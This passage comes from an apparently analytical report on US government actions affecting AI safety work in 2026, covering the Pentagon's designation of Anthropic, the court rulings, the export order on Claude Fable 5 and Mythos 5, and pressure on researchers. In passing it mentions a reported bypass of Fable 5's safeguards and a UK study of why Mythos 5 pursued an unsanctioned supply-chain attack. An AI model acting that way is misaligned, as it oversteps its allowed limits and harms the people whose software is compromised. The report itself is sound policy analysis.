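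The accountability argument is a good reason for the department to reject Anthropic's terms. It would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limits, because a few companies would then be setting military policy. But Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so it is hard to call Anthropic's refusal a veto. The argument also does not justify making a housing regulator stop using Claude, or requiring military contractors to give it up in their civilian work.

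### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In both cases, it claimed that the government had misused its powers, punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result | Type of ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | All the sanctions before it blocked | Preliminary |
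| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Suspension of the 2018-law designation refused | Preliminary |
| 27 August | California district court | Designation under section 3252 unlawful | Final, open to appeal |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Designation under the 2018 law upheld, 2–1 | Final unless the court rehears it |

The two preliminary rulings conflict less than they appear to. In March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation while the case continued, but left the department free to change suppliers by lawful means. In April, the D.C. Circuit (2026) considered only who would suffer more in the meantime, without discussing who was right. It decided that a financial risk to one company mattered less than judges managing the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict. It also called Anthropic's challenges "substantial" and agreed to hear them quickly.

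#### The August ruling in California

Lin concluded in the final decision that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his post. Michael wrote in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the department's terms without speaking publicly. Lin disagreed, because the department had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without recording any supply chain concern and raised one only after the dispute became public.

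Lin also thought the government had not acted as though it really expected sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

She also ruled for Anthropic on the other main points. The company had received no warning and no chance to reply, although a reply could have corrected the memorandum's central technical error. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the company cannot reach or change a model once the department has installed it. Section 3252 concerns hidden sabotage by adversaries, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department had skipped required steps, and it conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

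Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled against the company on some claims over agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps. Her ruling doesn't require any agency to buy Claude.

#### The September ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks. In their view, this training "manipulates" the product's design, and the supplier's motive is irrelevant. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. But they thought the department could reasonably fear that Claude would fail to do work the department considered necessary and permitted by contract.

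By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading fits the law's purpose better, since a buyer who knows about a restriction can plan around it or buy elsewhere, but can't do so with a hidden defect. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "an adversary".

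That difference in wording explains why the courts could disagree about the designation. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims, and the wording doesn't explain the courts' disagreement about free speech, because the First Amendment is the same under both laws. Anthropic stressed the conflict between the courts when it asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic said the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

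On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are little evidence of how often it refuses.

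At the start of December 2026, the section 3252 designation therefore had no effect, and the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the department, but other agencies may buy it. Lin's permanent injunction prevents the agencies from carrying out the president's order. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported no further action in the California case when it described the two rulings.

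### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Within hours of the sanctions, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said it had kept three limits: the department would not use them for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI said it would run the models in its own cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve its security-cleared staff. In early March, after criticism, it announced extra wording against intentional surveillance of Americans.

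OpenAI's published weapons clause applied only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control, so it would not forbid a weapon from acting alone if those rules allowed it. Anthropic's ban did not depend on those rules, although OpenAI's limits sound stricter. Amodei called OpenAI's safety measures "safety theater" in a staff memo that the press later obtained. He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion deserves somewhat less weight.

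The agreement is relevant to the department's motive. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's were, the department punished Anthropic for limits it accepted from OpenAI, which supports Lin's finding of retaliation. If OpenAI's limits mostly restate existing law, the department was consistent in insisting on all lawful uses. Outsiders would need to see the whole contract to tell which is true.

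### Whether the sanctions deter safety work

A usage limit is a company's policy about its customers, not a piece of research. None of the sanctions required anyone to stop testing models or to withhold a result. The sanctions count as interference, as defined for the other cases, only if they made companies less willing to look for dangers, publish what they found or act on it.

If refusing the Pentagon's terms had meant losing only the contract, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million over two years. It estimated that the full sanctions would have cost more than ten times as much in a single year. A company that makes the same comparison may decide that a restriction is not worth the risk, even if its engineers believe it is justified.

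The sanctions are relevant to research because Anthropic based its limits partly on testing. Amodei told the department that the limits reflected how the company's models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". A developer that expects to be punished for acting on such findings has less reason to look for them. The record the government filed to justify the designation also included a long essay by Amodei on the dangers of AI. In November, an allied think tank cited Anthropic's statements about those dangers in arguing against a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that published warnings may be used against it.

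The September ruling bears even more directly on research, because it treats restrictions trained into a model as a possible supply chain risk. Most leading developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which is a standard safety method. The ruling applies only to federal purchasing, and the secretary must still find that exclusion is necessary, so a developer with no military business has little to fear. But a supplier can no longer assume that good intentions will protect it. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warned that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

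There is much less evidence that anyone has actually been deterred. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin's court that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about catastrophic misuse. Trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. This is evidence of fear and lost business, but Lin's opinion cites no company that weakened a safety restriction or held back a paper. Lin didn't need to cite one, because the legal test is whether the government's action would discourage a person of ordinary firmness, not whether it did discourage anyone.

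Some evidence also suggests that the sanctions may not push companies to drop their limits or stay silent. Anthropic kept its limits, sued the government and went on criticising it. In April the D.C. Circuit found no proof that the company had been silenced during the litigation, though that period had lasted only a month. The court also noted signs that the publicity had helped Anthropic, whose app had risen to second place in the app store. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI advertised limits of its own. If a company can win customers by refusing the Pentagon, it has a reason to keep its restrictions.

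Anthropic is a poor test of deterrence, however, because it is rich and well known for its concern with safety, and Lin's March order spared it most of the harm. A smaller company that quietly accepted "any lawful use" would leave no lawsuit or interviews as evidence. Hegseth's January memorandum would also have pushed suppliers towards those terms even without sanctions, so a change in their policies after February would not by itself prove that they feared being sanctioned.

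A better test would compare developers that sell to the department with similar ones that do not. If only the military suppliers removed restrictions or published fewer results about their models' failures after February, and their staff cited Anthropic as the reason in internal messages, that would be strong evidence that the sanctions deterred them. AI companies already have another reason for caution, because Michael, who treated Anthropic's public criticism as a sign of hostility, now runs the Super Intelligence Force's effort to have them report breaches and jailbreaks early. His memorandum objected to statements in the press rather than to private reports, but companies will probably remember it when deciding how frankly to describe their own models' failures.

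## The export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department forbade the company to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. The order lasted 18 days. The Pentagon had called Claude a risk to the Pentagon's own systems, whereas Commerce thought the new models too dangerous for foreigners to use. To that extent the order was a safety measure, but it also kept foreign researchers away from a model whose dangers they were studying.

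### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Outside testers had already examined both. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access before release.

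Researchers at Amazon then reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the warning to the government (Reddie, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, 2026). An administration official said that the government first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick required a licence before Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 reached a foreign national anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg article carried by News Times (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a lawsuit over the order, reports that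 Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running. Reddie suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, though 90 minutes was hardly enough time to verify the citizenship of what Anthropic said were hundreds of millions of users.

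### Two weeks of pressure and negotiation

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, and the European Commission warned that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what the legal basis and technical evidence were, what the criteria were for restoring access, and whether other available models had the same abilities (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an American company that had lost access to Fable 5 because it employed developers in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026).

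Meanwhile, two White House offices asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on 26 June. It called the limit a "short-term step" towards wider availability in the coming weeks.

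On the same day, Lutnick partly relaxed the order on Anthropic by exempting a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He also reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Mythos 5, the less protected model, returned first because the government could approve its users by name.

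Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter to close the reported gap, which also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It also made four commitments:

- designated government partners would get expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
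- Anthropic would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- it would provide staff and computing power for joint research with the government
- it would work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry

Anthropic did not describe these commitments as conditions for lifting the order, and said some of them continued existing work. But when Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, he had cited a promise to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases", so a bargain seems likely. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a later post in which he said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Yet the president's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing and avoided a licensing system.

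In July, sources told CNBC that both companies would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most capable cyber models. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A company whose rival had just lost its best product for 18 days would probably hesitate to refuse.

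Negotiation reversed the order, and Legion dropped its suit once the models were available again, so no court ruled on whether the government had the power it claimed.

### The legal instrument

US export law usually works through published lists. A company looks up its product, checks which destinations require a licence, and applies for one if necessary. With an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department instead tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence, and the requirement binds that company without any public rule.

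Lutnick cited two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in an analysis published by Mondaq. Under section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, the department can temporarily control "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. Under section 744.22(b) of its export regulations, it can require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

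The letter applied to people inside the United States through the legal concept of a "deemed export". If an Indian engineer in San Francisco reads controlled technical data, the law treats this as an export to India. The regulations normally exempt permanent residents, but Anthropic described the order as covering any foreign national.

The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Earlier policy had concerned model weights. Whoever has the weights can run the model, so sending them abroad resembles exporting a machine. Customers of a hosted model send questions to Anthropic's computers and get answers back, but they never receive the weights.

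The department had previously treated this kind of service as outside its control. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies still relied on these opinions, and that a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access. The bill suggests that its sponsors thought the department did not already have that power. Even the export rules on cryptography had applied to code that a foreign reader could keep.

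The order's geographical scope was also new. The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. The 2018 law provides for consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology, and the four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed that process.

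The legal case for the order has some merit. Export law is broad, and a foreign spy who can use a hosted model to break into a network gets most of the benefit without seeing its weights. A rule that controlled only the weights would not address this danger. But the same reasoning could cover almost any online service with both civilian and military uses, and Lutnick's letter set no limit that another company could rely on.

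### Competing accounts of the motive

Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. Reuters reported, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (published by iTnews), that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. The reports are compatible because the warning repeats the regulation's legal test without giving evidence that anyone had met it. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow gap in Fable 5's safeguards.

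The official who spoke to Axios gave a more practical reason: the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks. Delay is useful because a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. The exemption of 26 June fits this explanation, because it restored Mythos 5 to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. But the original order had denied those same organisations the model for two weeks.

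Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds a third account, mentioning a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and that officials feared an adversary might copy its abilities. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is true, it would explain why officials used export law, but one anonymous source is not enough to establish it.

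None of these reasons fits the order's scope well. A method for bypassing safeguards is as useful to an American criminal as to a foreign one, so a rule based on nationality does little to prevent misuse. Such a rule makes more sense against espionage, but the risk of Chinese or Russian espionage does not explain a ban on British government testers. The mismatch could be explained if the government wrote the order in haste, or if it expected that Anthropic would have to shut the models down completely.

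Officials may also have wanted to punish Anthropic. The administration had been feuding with the company for months, and a judge in California later found that other officials had retaliated against it. But the request to OpenAI suggests that punishment was not the main motive. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and officials still asked it to hold back GPT-5.6. A source quoted by Gold in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* said both officials and the company considered that model "on par" with Mythos. Anthropic received an order with penalties rather than a request, which could reflect hostility or the fact that OpenAI agreed to the limit while Anthropic had reportedly refused to pause.

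David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. The accusation has some force because Anthropic asks governments to take AI risks seriously. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow weakness would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

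The two sides used different standards of danger. Anthropic considered how much its model added to what attackers could already do with other models, and said it added nothing in the reported case. The government seems to have considered only whether the model had a dangerous ability. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the government's approach too easily, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that officials could call sensitive, so this approach needs a published threshold to limit its use. CAISI could make the measurements, but there was no public standard for which results should lead to which restrictions.

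Fear of the models' cyber abilities is therefore the best-supported motive, and the feud may have made officials less patient. None of these accounts suggests that anyone wanted to stop safety research.

### Who lost access, and for how long

| Group | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Barred 12–30 June | Barred 12–26 June |
| Exempted partners, with their foreign staff | Off 12 June–1 July | Off 12–26 June |
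| Independent researchers without special access | Off 12 June–1 July | Never available |
| Foreign testers, including UK AISI | Off 12 June–1 July | Barred 12–30 June, possibly off for longer |

The order's clearest effect on safety work was inside Anthropic. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams. While the order was in force, it had to strengthen those safeguards to satisfy the government. Any foreign nationals on the team could not legally use the model they were working to safeguard, at least until the exemption of 26 June let them work with Mythos 5. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or which projects stopped.

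The order barred foreign researchers outside Anthropic from using the models, and Anthropic's shutdown then cut off outside American researchers too. Before the launch, Anthropic had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses with the US government, UK AISI and several private testing groups. That testing was finished, so the order mainly interrupted follow-up studies and kept new researchers from starting. CAISI could continue its work, since it tested the new safeguards before the models returned. For about two weeks, the US government was one of the few bodies able to check whether its own restriction was justified.

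The interruption lasted only 18 days, and researchers could still use Anthropic's older models. It also did not end UK AISI's work on Mythos 5. In October UK AISI published an investigation of why the model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which compromises software that others rely on. An 18-day gap matters more to someone testing a newly released model than to a team on a year-long project, because millions of people begin using a model in its first weeks, when its failures are not yet well known.

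The damage to cooperation between governments may last longer. At a meeting in Seoul, delegates from national AI safety institutes asked for earlier access to relevant US information before Washington took similar action again. Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, said the order had unsettled them (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatile controls undercut global safety and governance. Institutes cannot easily plan a long study of a model they may lose at 90 minutes' notice.

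The exemption of 26 June is the best evidence that the harm to research was a side effect, since officials who wanted to stop the work would have had little reason to readmit Anthropic's foreign staff. It also makes the original order harder to justify, because it shows that a narrower one was possible. If Lutnick had exempted those staff and specific testing bodies from the start, he could have kept the models from the public and from foreign spies while the people measuring the danger kept working. The UN committee's test requires the least restrictive means that would work, and the original order failed it even if the fear behind the order was reasonable.

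### The British testers and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and gave access only to vetted American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said that UK AISI did not receive the model before its release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. In spring the institute had been the only non-American government body to test the first Mythos model. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced that model, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

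At first the exclusion was known only as Anthropic's decision. Some British officials suspected that the US government had asked for it but had no confirmation, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic declined to comment. It had said earlier that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This shows that officials had some say over who received the model, but not that they had told Anthropic to exclude UK AISI.

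Later in September, news organisations reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The request had a precedent in the June executive order, which provided for the US government to preview models before any other trusted partner, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains.

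The most direct link to the US government came on 12 October, in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Drawing on the Telegraph, LBC reported that Anthropic had stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request. Neither Anthropic nor the White House has publicly confirmed this. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

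UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same week that Mythos 5.1 came out, which complicates LBC's account. If the White House had already asked both companies to exclude the institute, OpenAI either ignored the request or had given access before receiving it. Officials might also have asked Anthropic first and OpenAI later. The link is plausible, and the June order gave Anthropic a strong reason to comply with even an informal request, but the published dates are not enough to establish what happened.

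The Trump administration then reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it was unclear from the announcement whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

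## Pressure on individual researchers and independent groups in the United States and China

UK AISI had a minister to argue for its access to American models. A university researcher or small non-profit has much less protection when a senator asks prosecutors about their work, or an agency cancels a grant or refuses a visa. American officials did all of these things between 2023 and 2026, but mostly to people working on diversity, the environment or harmful online content rather than the dangers of advanced AI. Research on online harms overlaps a little with AI safety because language models can produce disinformation, but a visa ban on a campaigner against hate speech does not prove that anyone wants to stop tests for dangerous AI abilities. In China, the best-known pressure concerns travel, and official policy treats control of political content as part of AI safety.

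| US action | Legal power | Work affected | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| House committee letter, December 2023 | Congressional oversight | Advanced AI | Half the signatories later sought more money for the institute |
| Senator Cruz's letter, November 2024 | Foreign agents law | Advanced AI | No known charge or registration |
| Grant terminations, 2025 | Conditions of the grants | Diversity, environmental justice, online harms | Courts restored some grants |
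| Visa bans, December 2025 | Immigration law | Online harms | A judge temporarily blocked one deportation |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, 2026 | The commission's investigative powers | Safety at AI companies | No known findings |

### The House Science Committee and NIST's grants

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director about the new AI Safety Institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, presented the letter as a request for care in funding research. The members complained that AI safety researchers often relied on one another's findings without outside experts to criticise and improve them.

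NIST had not disclosed which groups it planned to fund. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* cited two unnamed people who said one was RAND, a large American research institute. In a footnote, the members of Congress cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as a worrying example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. Their caution was reasonable, because fuller results that RAND published in January 2024 showed no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams made with a language model and those made without one.

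The members used Congress's ordinary power to question an agency it funds, and their letter could not cancel a grant. They also did not seem hostile to the institute. Two months later, three of the six, Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, signed a request for another $10 million to establish it, according to the Office of Representative Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Because NIST kept its plans private, outsiders cannot tell whether the letter changed any award. The letter is better evidence of a dispute about scientific quality than of interference.

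### Safety groups as possible foreign agents

In a letter to the attorney general on 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Senator Ted Cruz argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British non-profit that studies policy for advanced AI, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). This law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities and payments.

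Cruz pointed out that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain and that its American branch was a shell with a "virtual office". GovAI's staff had lobbied officials in Washington, commented on proposed AI policies and spoken at a Senate forum. It was also about to host a conference with UK AISI in San Francisco on how companies should handle severe risks from frontier models.

Cruz's legal argument had some basis. A foreign principal can be any organisation based abroad, so he did not have to show that the British government controlled GovAI. The law exempts purely academic and scientific work, but he argued that a group loses this exemption when it also advocates policies. On such a broad reading, though, many foreign research institutes might have to register if an American colleague commented on a draft rule. They would still be allowed to do their research, but they would be on the same list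 as lobbyists for foreign governments.

Cruz's stated reasons were that European-style rules would help China overtake American companies and bring censorship to the United States. He described the supposed risks of AI as disinformation, bias and environmental damage, and hardly discussed the dangers the conference was about. His letter affected people who work on advanced AI, although he objected to them largely as would-be censors.

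The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) presented the letter as a call for a Justice Department investigation. Cruz's formal requests were narrower. He asked for GovAI's registration date, if it had one, and the department's communications with GovAI for his own inquiry, as FedScoop also reported. He was in the Senate minority at the time and could not compel an answer.

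No charge or registration is known to have followed. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made a prosecution of GovAI less likely. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* calls that year its "most productive research year yet". This suggests that the letter did little damage to GovAI's output, though an annual report would be unlikely to mention American partners who had avoided working with GovAI.

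Cruz became the committee's chairman in 2025 and then investigated an American group, the Future of Privacy Forum. He accused it of using federal grants to promote state AI laws, including a Texas bill modelled on European rules, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Asking how a group spent public money is normal oversight. His complaints again concerned speech and diversity rather than dangerous AI abilities.

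By 2026, people who warn that AI could cause human extinction had also come under suspicion of foreign influence. Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a campaign against American data centres that he believed China was leading (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to DOJ*, 2026). His evidence included a panel on "the existential threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted in April, at which two of the four speakers were Chinese academics. Cotton acknowledged that nobody in the network he described had been charged under the Foreign Agents Registration Act.

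Six House members sent the department a similar request on 21 July (Office of Representative Lance Gooden, 2026). They relied largely on reports from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, but also cited OpenAI's finding that influence operations linked to China were targeting American debates about AI. Governments have good reason to investigate such covert campaigns. But the members also asked whether "any organizations" that lobby on AI infrastructure or export controls should register, and many American safety groups have views on both.

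Neither letter asked the department to examine a safety laboratory or an evaluation team. A list kept by ICNL, a centre for non-profit law, shows that members of Congress have also made such requests about climate groups and the anti-war group Code Pink, so AI safety advocates seem to be one more target of a common political tactic.

### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) resisted the National Security Agency's attempts to control cryptography grants in the 1970s. On 18 April 2025, it began cancelling grants in other fields. Its *Statement of NSF priorities* (2025) explains that it ended awards that no longer matched its priorities, including those on diversity, environmental justice and misinformation. The NSF would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation that "could be used to infringe on the constitutionally protected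 speech rights" of Americans.

The National Science Foundation used keyword searches to help choose which grants to terminate, and sent out almost identical letters, mostly on Fridays, over about four weeks. It had ended 1,665 grants by 28 May, as Judge John Cronan (2025) recorded in *New York v. National Science Foundation*. The agency relied on a grant condition that lets it end awards that no longer serve its goals, and it accepted no appeals, on the ground that it had not accused anyone of wrongdoing.

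One cancelled grant funded research on online harms by a Boston University team, led by Marshall Van Alstyne, that studied how to encourage social media users to check their sources (The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025)). The categories the NSF listed do not include loss of control or tests for dangerous abilities, and the agency named AI as an administration priority. A keyword search could still have caught a project on biased language models or AI-generated disinformation, so some work adjacent to AI safety may have lost funding. But the terminations are not evidence of a campaign against research on advanced AI.

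The lawsuits are more relevant to AI safety because they show what protection a scientist would have against such a campaign. Sixteen states sued to restore their universities' grants, and Cronan refused on 1 August 2025. He thought the states were in essence asking for money under a contract, and federal law sends such claims above $10,000 to the specialised Court of Federal Claims. Scientific and labour organisations brought a separate case in Washington, where Judge Jia Cobb also refused to restore the grants while the case continued (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation*). In March 2026 she let part of it proceed, including the challenge to the NSF's change of priorities (Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026)). The two sides were still exchanging arguments in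 September.

Researchers at the University of California did better in June 2025, when Judge Rita Lin, who later ruled on the sanctions against Anthropic, ordered the NSF and two other agencies to restore their grants. In *Thakur v. Trump* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel found that the claims of researchers who complained only of receiving a form letter without an explanation probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. But it left the order in place for those who had lost grants under presidential orders against diversity programmes, because the agencies had apparently targeted them for their perceived viewpoints, which the First Amendment forbids.

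Under this distinction, an agency that gives a scientist no reason for cutting a grant is harder to challenge in an ordinary federal court than one that names the ideas it dislikes in its orders. If officials openly cut a safety grant because the researcher warns about extinction, the researcher could rely on the ruling for the second group. If they said only that priorities had changed, the researcher would probably have to use other documents to prove the real reason.

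Political control over grants may also become routine. On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final say on federal grants, as Taylor and Zhang (2026) report in *FYI science policy news*. The appointees could also end grants they thought no longer met an agency's priorities. In AI safety, as in any other field, an appointee with little knowledge of the subject could reject a proposal that scientific reviewers had recommended, such as one for an evaluation. The administration can argue that voters should control public spending through the people they elect.

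### The visa bans of December 2025

In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of the German group HateAid, and Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused them of organised efforts to make American platforms "punish American viewpoints they oppose", according to Fortune (2025).

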